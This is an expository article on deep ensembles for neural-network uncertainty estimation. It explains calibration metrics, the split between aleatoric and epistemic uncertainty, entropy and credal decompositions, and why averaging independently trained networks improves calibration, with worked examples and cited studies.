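# Deep ensembles for uncertainty estimation, and why their computing cost excludes them from some deployed systems

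## What does it mean for a neural network's confidence to be reliable?

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks of the same design, trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. The ensemble's answer is the average of their predicted probabilities, and the amount they disagree is a sign of uncertainty. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) calls deep ensembles the "de facto gold standard" for estimating the uncertainty of a network's predictions. It also names their main drawback, which is that five networks need five times the computing, memory and storage of one. A common view is that this rules ensembles out of many deployed systems, especially those that must answer immediately. Whether the extra resources are justified depends first on how good a single network's confidence already is, and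 judging that requires some definitions.

### From scores to probabilities

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of $K$ classes. Its last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts scores of 3 for "cat", 1 for "dog" and 0 for "fox" into probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4%. The network answers "cat", and its confidence is the probability of that answer, 84%. Softmax guarantees that the outputs are positive and sum to one, but it doesn't guarantee that answers with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time.

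Training is supposed to tie confidence to accuracy, but it does so imperfectly. The usual training procedure adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the correct label on each training example. Even after a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, the training objective still improves if the probabilities of the correct labels move from, say, 95% towards 100%. Training therefore keeps increasing the network's confidence, and the network becomes highly confident even when it makes mistakes on new inputs.

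In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error on unseen photographs fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for those photographs got worse. A five-layer network of 1990s design was less accurate on this task, but its average confidence closely matched its accuracy. They also found that deeper and wider networks were more overconfident, as were networks with weaker penalties on large weights, but they did not claim that these choices cause the overconfidence.

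### Calibration and how to measure it

Suppose a network gives 100 answers, each with a confidence of 90%. If 90 of them are right, the network is calibrated at that level. If only 75 are right, it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. Perfect calibration means that the match holds at every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(\text{answer is correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

Calibration belongs to groups of predictions. One wrong answer at 90% proves nothing, since one in ten should be wrong.

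The most common summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ predictions into $B$ bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions $n_b$ in its bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

If we add to the 100 answers above another 100 with a confidence of 60%, of which 60 are right, the gaps are 0.15 and 0, and the ECE is 0.075. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.165.

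The measured ECE depends on how the predictions are binned. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), and warned that ECE estimates can be strongly biased. ECE values from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable.

Overconfidence is also less universal than the 2017 results suggested. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models and found that several newer designs were both more accurate and better calibrated than their predecessors. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three still newer models were underconfident on ordinary test photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older and less accurate model. But *Confidence Calibration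 in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) describes language models as often overconfident, and *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) reports a consistently poor match between confidence and accuracy in general-purpose models that answer questions about images. A model's calibration has to be measured, because nobody can infer it from the model's accuracy or age.

### Why one number is not enough

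Two other measures judge the probabilities directly, without bins. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at the probability that the model gave to the true answer $y_i$ for each input $x_i$:

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

This is also the usual training objective for classifiers. (Guo and colleagues write it as a sum, without dividing by $n$.) The Brier score is the squared distance between the whole list of predicted probabilities and the truth, where the truth counts as 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other:

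$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(p_k(x_i) - \mathbf{1}\{y_i = k\}\bigr)^2$$

Some authors also divide the Brier score by the number of classes, which shrinks the values without changing any ranking. Lower is better for both measures. If the photograph above shows a cat, the prediction has an NLL of 0.17 and a Brier score of 0.04. If it shows a fox, which got 4%, the NLL is 3.17 and the Brier score is 1.64. The Brier score can't exceed 2, but the NLL grows without limit as the probability of the true answer approaches zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it.

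NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term through a forecaster's incentives: a rule is proper if no forecast earns a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other forecast earns a worse one. They treat scores as rewards to maximise. Most recent work prefers penalties to minimise, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes, and the idea is the same either way. For the Brier score with two classes a line of algebra shows it. If an event has true probability $q$ and the forecast is $p$, the expected score is

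$$2q(1-p)^2 + 2(1-q)p^2 = 2(p-q)^2 + 2q(1-q)$$

The forecaster controls only the term $2(p-q)^2$, which is smallest at $p = q$. Shading the forecast up or down can only hurt.

ECE lacks this property, so a model can achieve a perfect ECE without giving useful predictions. Suppose 10% of a clinic's scans show a disease, and a model returns "healthy, 90%" for every scan. The model is right 90% of the time, which matches its confidence, so its ECE is zero even though it never finds a sick patient. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that always predicting the overall frequency of each class gives perfectly calibrated but uninformative predictions. The Brier score, where lower is better, does penalize this model. It scores 0.18, while a model that separated the sick from the healthy with certainty would score 0.

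The lazy model lacks sharpness, Gneiting and Raftery's word for how concentrated the predicted probabilities are. In their example, a weather forecast for the fourth of July that only repeats the historical record for that date is calibrated by construction, but often too vague to be much use. Forecasts should be as sharp as they can be while staying calibrated. A method that improves ECE alone may have made the predicted probabilities more accurate or only less sharp, so a comparison of uncertainty methods also needs NLL or the Brier score.

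### Two sources of uncertainty

A confidence of 50% can reflect different kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with a vocabulary question. The result of a fair coin toss is uncertain because the process is random, and records of earlier tosses do not reduce this aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who speaks no Swahili is just as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail", but could look it up in a dictionary. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and more information can reduce it.

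A single probability doesn't show whether a prediction is uncertain because the outcome is random or because the predictor lacks knowledge. Someone who knows a coin is fair gives heads a 50% probability, and so does someone who has no idea how the coin is biased. Distinguishing these cases requires a spread of plausible predictions for the same input, which an ensemble provides because its members can disagree.

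The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model and its inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when a model sees only one measurement of each object. The uncertainty in the overlap is aleatoric because more examples of the same kind would not reduce it. A second measurement may separate the classes cleanly, which removes the aleatoric uncertainty. But the model then has a harder function to learn from the same amount of data, so its epistemic uncertainty rises. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly treat the division as a modelling convention. Any claim to measure a prediction's epistemic uncertainty is therefore relative to a particular model and set of features, even though this is left unstated.

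### Inputs unlike the training data

All the measures above describe how a model behaves on test data, which usually comes from the same source as its training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model receives in use and its training data, such as one caused by a new camera, another season, or customers with different habits. Ovadia and colleagues distinguish shifted inputs that still belong to one of the model's classes, such as a rotated handwritten digit, from out-of-distribution inputs that belong to none, such as a letter shown to a digit classifier.

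A model will probably be less accurate on a shifted input, and its confidence should fall to match. Out-of-distribution inputs are harder to handle, because softmax must divide 100% probability among the digits even when the picture shows the letter B. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, illustrate this with a sketch of a two-class problem in which a model assigns a point far from all the training data to one class with probability 1. Accuracy and ECE are meaningless for out-of-distribution inputs because no available answer is correct, so researchers check whether confidence is lower on them than on familiar inputs.

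### Acting on an uncertainty estimate

When its confidence is low, a system can abstain, ask a person, or hand the case to another model. Minderer and colleagues give the example of sending medical images to a physician when the model's confidence is low. Guo and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its pedestrian detector has low confidence. A cascade uses confidence to save computation by running a small model first and calling a larger one only if the small model's answer is too uncertain.

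Each of these needs a confidence threshold, and poor calibration can make that threshold costly. If a wrong diagnosis costs a hospital ten times as much as a doctor's review, accepting the model's answer is cheaper than a review whenever its chance of error is below 10%. The hospital therefore sends every case with a confidence under 90% to a doctor. If answers at 90% confidence are in fact right only 75% of the time, 100 such cases will contain 25 errors instead of the expected 10. Those errors cost as much as 250 reviews, while having a doctor review every case would have cost only 100.

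The source of the uncertainty also matters when the system can choose what to do next. Collecting more training examples of a rare condition can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it won't help with a scan that is too blurred to read. In that case, the sensible response is to take another scan.

### The two usual rivals

Engineers who want better confidence without training several networks have two standard options, and most studies of ensembles include both for comparison.

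Temperature scaling divides all of a trained network's scores by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax, without retraining the network. With $T = 2$, the scores 3, 1 and 0 from the earlier example give "cat" 63% instead of 84%. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence and one below 1 raises it, so the method can correct overconfidence or underconfidence. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest NLL on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second on ordinary hardware. The order of the classes stays the same, so the network's answers and accuracy do not change. Guo and colleagues used this method to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. Each prediction still needs only one forward pass (one run of the network on the input). However, the same $T$, fitted on familiar data, is used for every input, and Ovadia and colleagues found that this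 does not guarantee calibration under shift.

Monte Carlo dropout produces a range of predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Engineers normally turn it off once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times with different units missing, and averaging the results. The variation between runs measures the uncertainty. In one demonstration, they rotated an image of the digit 1 step by step and ran each version 100 times. At intermediate angles the network classified the image as a 5, but the outputs for the competing digits varied so widely that they overlapped. The label "5" alone would not have shown this uncertainty. A network already trained with dropout needs no retraining, but each prediction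 takes more computation. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw smooth plots and considered 10 enough for a reasonable estimate. With enough hardware to run the passes in parallel, the response takes no longer than a single pass, but ten passes still use ten times the computation.

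## How is a deep ensemble trained, and how is its uncertainty calculated?

Researchers combined neural networks to improve accuracy long before anyone used the combinations to estimate uncertainty. In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) tuned networks with cross-validation, which tests a model on data held back from training, then combined several similar networks to reduce the remaining error. For example, if three classifiers each get 20% of inputs wrong and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is wrong only about 10% of the time. In practice, classifiers trained on the same data fail on many of the same inputs, so the gain is smaller.

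The statistician Leo Breiman developed two ways to make the members' mistakes less alike. Bagging, from 1996, trains each member on a different random sample of the training data. Random forests, from 2001, do this with decision trees and also restrict each split in a tree to a random subset of the input's features. Breiman proved that a forest's error has an upper limit, and that this limit falls as the trees become more accurate and their predictions less correlated. Accuracy and low correlation can conflict, because a member that sees less data differs more from the others but is usually less accurate.

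By the mid-2010s, ensembles of networks were common in image recognition contests. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016; published 2017) tested whether ensembles also gave good uncertainty estimates. Most work on uncertainty then used Bayesian neural networks, which start from a probability distribution over possible weights, update it with the training data, and average the predictions over all weights that remain plausible. The exact calculation is infeasible, and the approximations were often slow and hard to implement. Monte Carlo dropout was simpler, but Lakshminarayanan and his DeepMind colleagues suspected that it worked mainly as an ensemble of networks with shared weights, so fully separate networks were the obvious thing to try.

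An ensemble makes a weaker assumption than Bayesian averaging, which assumes that one of the candidate models is true and shifts its weight to the best one as data accumulate. An ensemble always weights its members equally, which can help when no single candidate is right.

### Training the members

The procedure has few steps:

1. Choose a network that outputs a probability distribution, and a proper scoring rule as its training loss.
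2. Make $M$ copies of the network, each with different random starting weights. The recommended default is $M = 5$.
3. Train every copy on the full training set, shuffling the examples differently for each.
4. Optionally, train on a slightly altered version of each example as well (adversarial training).
5. For a new input, run all $M$ networks and average their predicted distributions.

The members exchange no information during training, so engineers can train them at the same time on separate machines.

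For classification, the choice of loss usually changes nothing, because the standard loss is the NLL, which is already a proper scoring rule. Regression, where the network predicts a number such as a price, does need a change. A regression network normally outputs one number, and its training minimizes the squared error, so it gives no indication of uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a network with two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and treated them as a Gaussian distribution. Up to a constant, the NLL of the true value $y$ is

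$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The first term penalizes a large variance, and the second penalizes errors that are large relative to the predicted variance. If the prediction is off by 2, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 2.00, a variance of 4 gives 1.19, and a variance of 16 gives 1.51. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so the network learns to predict the size of its own error. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that a large predicted variance also shrinks the training signal for the mean, so the network may never learn to fit regions it fits badly at the start. Later versions of the loss reweight the examples to correct this.

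Bagging was the obvious candidate for making the members differ, but it made the results worse. A bootstrap sample, the kind that bagging uses, draws $N$ examples at random from a training set of $N$, putting each one back after drawing it. The chance that a given example appears at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)^N \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.632$$

With bagging, each member would see only about 63% of the distinct training examples, and deep networks generally need all the data they can get. It suits models that would otherwise come out identical every time. Neural networks have many different solutions that fit the training data, and random starting weights and shuffling the data were enough to lead the members to different ones.

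Adversarial training makes predictions change more smoothly around the training examples. For each example $x$ with label $y$, it computes how the loss $\ell$ responds to small changes in the input and moves every input value slightly in the direction that increases the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x \ell(\theta, x, y)\bigr)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, and $\varepsilon$ is 1% of the input's range, or 2.55 for pixel values between 0 and 255. The network then trains on both $x$ and $x'$ with the same label. This adversarial training helped at every ensemble size on handwritten digits. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as $M$ grew. The paper doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that averaging several networks also smooths the predictions, which leaves less for adversarial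 training to improve. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Jain and Bates, 2025) defines the method without adversarial training. Its ensemble members differ only in the random seeds that set the starting weights and the order of the data.

### Combining the predictions

For classification, the ensemble's probability for class $k$ is the plain average of the members' probabilities:

$$\bar p_k = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,k}$$

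The ensemble averages its members' probabilities, which can give a less confident answer than averaging their logits before the softmax. If one member gives a class 98% and another gives it 50%, the averaged probability is 74%, whereas averaging the logits would give 87.5%.

For regression, the average of $M$ Gaussians is a mixture with mean $\bar\mu$, the average of the members' means, and variance

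$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2$$

The first term is the average of the members' predicted variances, which researchers interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the variance of their predicted means, which researchers interpret as epistemic uncertainty. Suppose three members predict delivery times of 10, 12 and 14 days, each with a variance of 1. The average variance is 1 and the variance of the means is 2.67, so the total is 3.67. If all three had predicted 12 days, the total would be 1.

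Lakshminarayanan and colleagues then replaced the mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance, because its quantiles are easier to compute. This loses information when the members' predictions fall into separate groups. If two members predict 10 days and three predict 20, the single Gaussian peaks at 16 days, a value to which every member may assign a low probability.

### Splitting the entropy

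Classification needs a different measure of spread, and the usual choice is entropy:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest, at $\log K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The original deep ensembles paper used the entropy of the averaged prediction to detect unfamiliar inputs, and separately measured how much the members disagreed. Gillis and Trappenberg credit Depeweg and colleagues (2018) with formalizing the decomposition that connects the two quantities.

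It takes two lines to derive. Since $\bar p_k$ is an average over members, the entropy of the averaged prediction is

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \log \bar p_k$$

Writing $\log \bar p_k$ as $\log p_{m,k} - \log (p_{m,k}/\bar p_k)$ splits this into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \log \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k}$$

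The first part is the average entropy of the members. The second is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of each member from the ensemble's prediction. KL divergence is zero when two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so this part is zero only when all members agree. It is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is how much learning which member produced the answer would tell someone about the answer, on average. The original paper's measure of disagreement is this quantity multiplied by $M$.

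Two inputs to a three-member ensemble show what the split adds. Each member gives a probability that the answer is "yes":

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.5 |
| Averaged probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Entropy of the average (nats) | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average member entropy (nats) | 0.693 | 0.296 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0 | 0.397 |

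For input B, the two confident members each have an entropy of 0.098 and the undecided one has 0.693, for an average of 0.296. The remaining 0.397 is disagreement. On the standard reading, A is a toss-up that more training data won't settle, while B is an input the networks haven't learned to handle. B is therefore the one worth labelling and adding to the training set.

### Does disagreement measure missing knowledge?

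The names "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for the two parts are open to dispute, though the algebra is not. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider a very large ensemble whose probabilities for "yes" are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a common way to represent complete ignorance. On a scale where the maximum is 1, the ensemble's mutual information, the epistemic part, is only 0.28, and the other 0.72 counts as aleatoric. Mutual information reaches its maximum when half the members are certain of "yes" and half are certain of "no". Such an ensemble rules out every probability in between, so it arguably represents less ignorance than the evenly spread one. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict better than it measures ignorance.

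They also object that the same spread of probabilities gives a different mutual information depending on where it lies between 0 and 1. In defence of this, Jain and Bates show that with two classes and plenty of data, mutual information is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability. The same variance therefore gives a higher mutual information when $p$ is close to 0 or 1. That seems reasonable, since further data helps most when a model is unsure about a nearly certain outcome.

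The aleatoric estimate can also be wrong, because it is computed from the same imperfect members. A learner with no training data should have maximum total uncertainty, all of it epistemic. Subtracting the epistemic part from the total then leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero, even if the task is to predict a fair coin. Wimmer and colleagues found a related problem when they trained ensembles of ten networks on between 1% and 100% of two image collections. The aleatoric estimate began high and fell as the training set grew, even though the noise in the images did not depend on the size of the training set. When they shrank the images to 3×3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply and the aleatoric estimate rose, as it should, but the epistemic estimate hardly changed.

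Small ensembles add a purely arithmetical limit, which Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, worked out. Take five members and two classes. If every member is completely certain, the vote can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the mutual information can only be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. Some combinations of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty remain impossible until the aleatoric part exceeds $\log(2)/M$, which is 0.139 nats for five members and 0.069 for ten. (The exact boundary of the impossible region is a proven result for two classes and a conjecture, supported by simulations, for more.)

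This limit affects confident ensembles most. If four members are certain of one class and the fifth gives it 90%, the aleatoric part is 0.065 nats and the epistemic part is 0.033. That is the smallest aleatoric part that five predictions with the same total uncertainty can have, so an ensemble this confident must show more aleatoric than epistemic uncertainty, regardless of what it has learned. In experiments with image classifiers, Christensen and colleagues found that the epistemic share fell to about 20% for the largest networks and rose when they added members. They think the limit partly explains the fall. A lower epistemic share in a bigger model is therefore weak evidence that the model has less left to learn.

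The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the part that more data can remove, conflicts with using mutual information to measure it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this with a case in which the label depends on a hidden fact with two equally likely values. The training data contain no information about that fact, but one observation of a different kind would reveal it. Measured by mutual information, all of this uncertainty is epistemic, although no amount of further training data would reduce it. A factory has a similar problem if it photographs only the fronts of its parts and the defects are on the backs.

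Jain and Bates studied which sources of uncertainty a deep ensemble captures. Its members share one training set, so their disagreement can't directly show how the predictions would have changed with a different sample of data. To measure this missing uncertainty, they made many versions of a training set by giving its examples random weights, and trained an ensemble on each version. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained 25 networks for each of 25 versions. The uncertainty from resampling the data was on average 11% as large as the uncertainty from random seeds. It was 30% as large on the larger ImageNet, 37% on news articles, and 66% on a set of 900 skin images. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered 84% to 98% of the uncertainty from seeds. Deep ensembles therefore capture uncertainty better with large training sets than with small medical ones, where much of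 it comes from the choice of data. The supporting theory assumes that the network can represent the true probabilities exactly, which Jain and Bates admit is doubtful in practice.

Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argue that much of the dispute over definitions is unnecessary, because each measure follows from a choice of loss. The log loss produces entropy and mutual information. The Brier score produces a split based on variances, which for input B assigns 61% of the total to disagreement, compared with 57% under the log loss. Their decomposition also contains a term for the gap between the model's predictions and reality, which nobody can calculate from the predictions alone. Mutual information is a sound measure of how much the members disagree, and it can rank inputs for review, but a value near zero doesn't show that the ensemble is correct, because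 five networks can agree closely and all be wrong.

### Pairwise and credal measures

Several alternatives keep the same trained networks and change only the calculation. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, point out that mutual information compares every member with the average, as if the average were the truth. Any member might be closer to the truth, so they compare the members with each other:

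$$\frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, p_j)$$

This expected pairwise KL divergence is never smaller than the mutual information. For input B, it is 1.25 nats, while the mutual information is 0.397. It has no upper limit, so a single member that gives some class almost no probability can dominate the result. If the two confident members moved from 0.98 and 0.02 to 0.999 and 0.001, the divergence would rise to 2.30, while the mutual information would rise only to 0.457. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a bounded version that compares each pair of members with the pair's average but loses some sensitivity.

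The pairwise measure made little difference to the scores of full ensembles in the 2023 tests. The researchers scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a random unusual image gets a higher uncertainty than a random ordinary ImageNet photograph (0.5 is guessing). With Monte Carlo dropout, the pairwise measure raised the score on images of unknown classes from 0.682 to 0.720. With an ensemble of separately trained networks, it raised that score only from 0.717 to 0.718, and it lowered the score on photographs chosen to fool classifiers from 0.890 to 0.880.

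*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, classifies nine such measures by which model makes the prediction and how the unknown truth is approximated. No measure was best in every setting. On data similar to the training data, the measure should match the model that makes the prediction, so a system that outputs the ensemble's average needs a different measure from one that outputs a single member's prediction.

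The split can also be calculated from variance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) does this separately for each label, which avoids the violations that Wimmer and colleagues found in mutual information. Adding up the results over the labels gives the same split as the Brier score.

Credal methods use the lowest and highest probability that any member gives each class, instead of averaging the members' predictions. They keep every distribution within those limits, and this set is called a credal set. The epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. For input A the set contains only the 50% prediction, so the result is zero. For input B the probability of "yes" can lie anywhere from 0.02 to 0.98, and the result is $0.693 - 0.098 = 0.595$ nats. Because the measure depends only on the extreme predictions, adding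 ten members that predict 0.5 would leave it at 0.595 for input B, while the mutual information would fall to 0.092. Disagreement by a few members therefore still shows in the measure, but one badly trained network can also have a large effect on it, so at least one credal method lets the user discard outlying predictions.

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods using 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10. At distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of places, a plain deep ensemble with mutual information had an AUROC of 0.900, a credal set built from ordinary ensemble members had 0.916, and the paper's own method had 0.927. That method also changes the training so that, in each batch, each member learns only from the examples with the highest loss. The share of examples used ranges from half for one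 member to all for another. The members then disagree partly because they were trained for different degrees of distribution shift and partly because of their random seeds.

The credal calculation can take longer than running the networks. In Wang and colleagues' timing test of a five-member ensemble, the networks' predictions took about 1.9 seconds, and finding the highest and lowest entropies took 116 seconds.

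## Why does averaging independently trained networks improve calibration?

Averaging improves calibration when the individual networks are overconfident. The ensemble is less confident than its members are on average and usually more accurate, so the gap between confidence and accuracy narrows. If the networks are already calibrated, the same changes make the ensemble underconfident. In either case, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood and Brier score are never worse than its members' average scores.

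### What averaging guarantees

Take one input with true answer $y$, and let $p_{m,y}$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to that answer. The function $-\log$ is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. This is Jensen's inequality, and here it reads

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{m,y}\Bigr) \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p_{m,y}$$

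The left side is the ensemble's NLL for this input and the right side is the members' average NLL. The inequality holds for every input, so it holds for every test set, whether or not the data resemble the training data. The two sides are equal only if all members give the true answer the same probability.

The Brier score allows an exact statement. Write $p_m$ for member $m$'s list of probabilities, $\bar p$ for the average list, and $y$ for the truth as a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Each member's error is then $p_m - y = (p_m - \bar p) + (\bar p - y)$. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives a cross term that contains the average of $p_m - \bar p$, which is zero. Rearranging the rest gives

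$$\|\bar p - y\|^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|p_m - y\|^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\|p_m - \bar p\|^2$$

The ensemble's Brier score equals its members' average Brier score minus the variance of their predictions. The variance doesn't depend on the true label, so engineers can calculate this improvement even on unlabelled inputs.

Suppose two ensemble members assign probabilities of 90% and 10% to the true answer to a yes-or-no question. Their negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204. The ensemble averages the two probabilities to 50%, which gives an NLL of 0.693. The members' Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The variance of their predictions, summed over both possible answers, is 0.32, so the ensemble's Brier score is 0.82 − 0.32 = 0.50.

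The first member alone would have done much better than the ensemble. The guarantee only promises to match or beat the average member, which is what an engineer would get, on average, by picking a member at random. Accuracy has no such guarantee. If three members give the true answer 51%, 51% and 1%, two of the three are right, but the average is 34% and the ensemble is wrong. (Its NLL is still better than the members' average, 1.07 against 1.98.)

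Averaging does not guarantee better calibration. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score both measure more than calibration, so an ensemble can improve on its members in both scores and still have a worse expected calibration error (ECE).

### Why averaging lowers confidence

Suppose the ensemble's answer is class $k$. No member can give $k$ a higher probability than it gives its own top answer, so

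$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}$$

An ensemble's confidence is at most the average of its members' confidences. It equals that average when every member gives the same top answer and is lower when their top answers differ. So even when all the members agree, which is evidence that they are right, averaging doesn't raise the ensemble's confidence above their average.

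For example, two classifiers might each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, with independent errors. Both are right on $0.8 \times 0.8 = 64\%$ of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68%. When they agree, they are right $64/68 = 94\%$ of the time. They disagree on the other 32%, and if they are equally confident, their average gives each answer a probability of 50%. This is the correct probability, because each classifier is equally likely to be wrong.

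Now suppose each classifier is always 95% confident, which is 15 points too high. When the two agree, their average confidence is 95% and they are right 94% of the time, so the pair is almost perfectly calibrated. If each classifier instead has 80% confidence, matching its accuracy, the pair is also 80% confident when they agree but still right 94% of the time, so it is underconfident by 14 points. Averaging reduces the ECE from 0.15 to 0.006 in the first case and raises it from 0 to 0.096 in the second.

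Multiplying the odds would have given the right answer for the honest classifiers. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and two independent opinions at those odds combine to 16 to 1, or 94%. But this is only correct if the errors are independent, which is rarely true of networks trained on the same data. Correlated errors make agreement weaker evidence, and they also reduce the number of disagreements that lower the confidence:

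| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of questions on which they agree | 68% | 84% | 100% |
| Accuracy when they agree | 94% | 86% | 80% |
| Gap when they agree, if each has 95% confidence | 1 point over | 9 points over | 15 points over |
| Gap when they agree, if each has 80% confidence | 14 points under | 6 points under | none |

With strongly correlated errors, averaging thus does little to correct overconfident members and little harm to calibrated ones.

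Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, proved a general version of this for two classes. They defined a score that is zero for a calibrated classifier, and tends to be positive for an overconfident one and negative for an underconfident one. If $p$ is the predicted probability of "yes" and $Y$ is 1 when the answer is "yes" and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\mathrm{DC}(p) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - p)^2 - p(1-p)\bigr]$$

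The first term is the actual squared error, and the second is the expected squared error if $p$ were the true probability. The ensemble's score equals the members' average score minus twice the variance of their predictions. If every member is calibrated, their average score is zero, so the ensemble's score is negative whenever two members' predictions differ. The variance that improves the Brier score therefore also makes an ensemble of calibrated networks underconfident.

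### Calibrating before or after averaging

These results suggest that engineers should calibrate the ensemble rather than its members. Rahaman and Thiery tested this on the full CIFAR-100 training set. They used temperature scaling, either on each network before averaging (pooling) or once on the averaged prediction:

| | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single networks, uncorrected | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
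| Average of the uncorrected networks | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Single networks, each calibrated | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Average of the calibrated networks | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |
| Average of the uncorrected networks, then calibrated | 78.4% | 3.4% | 0.770 | 0.303 |

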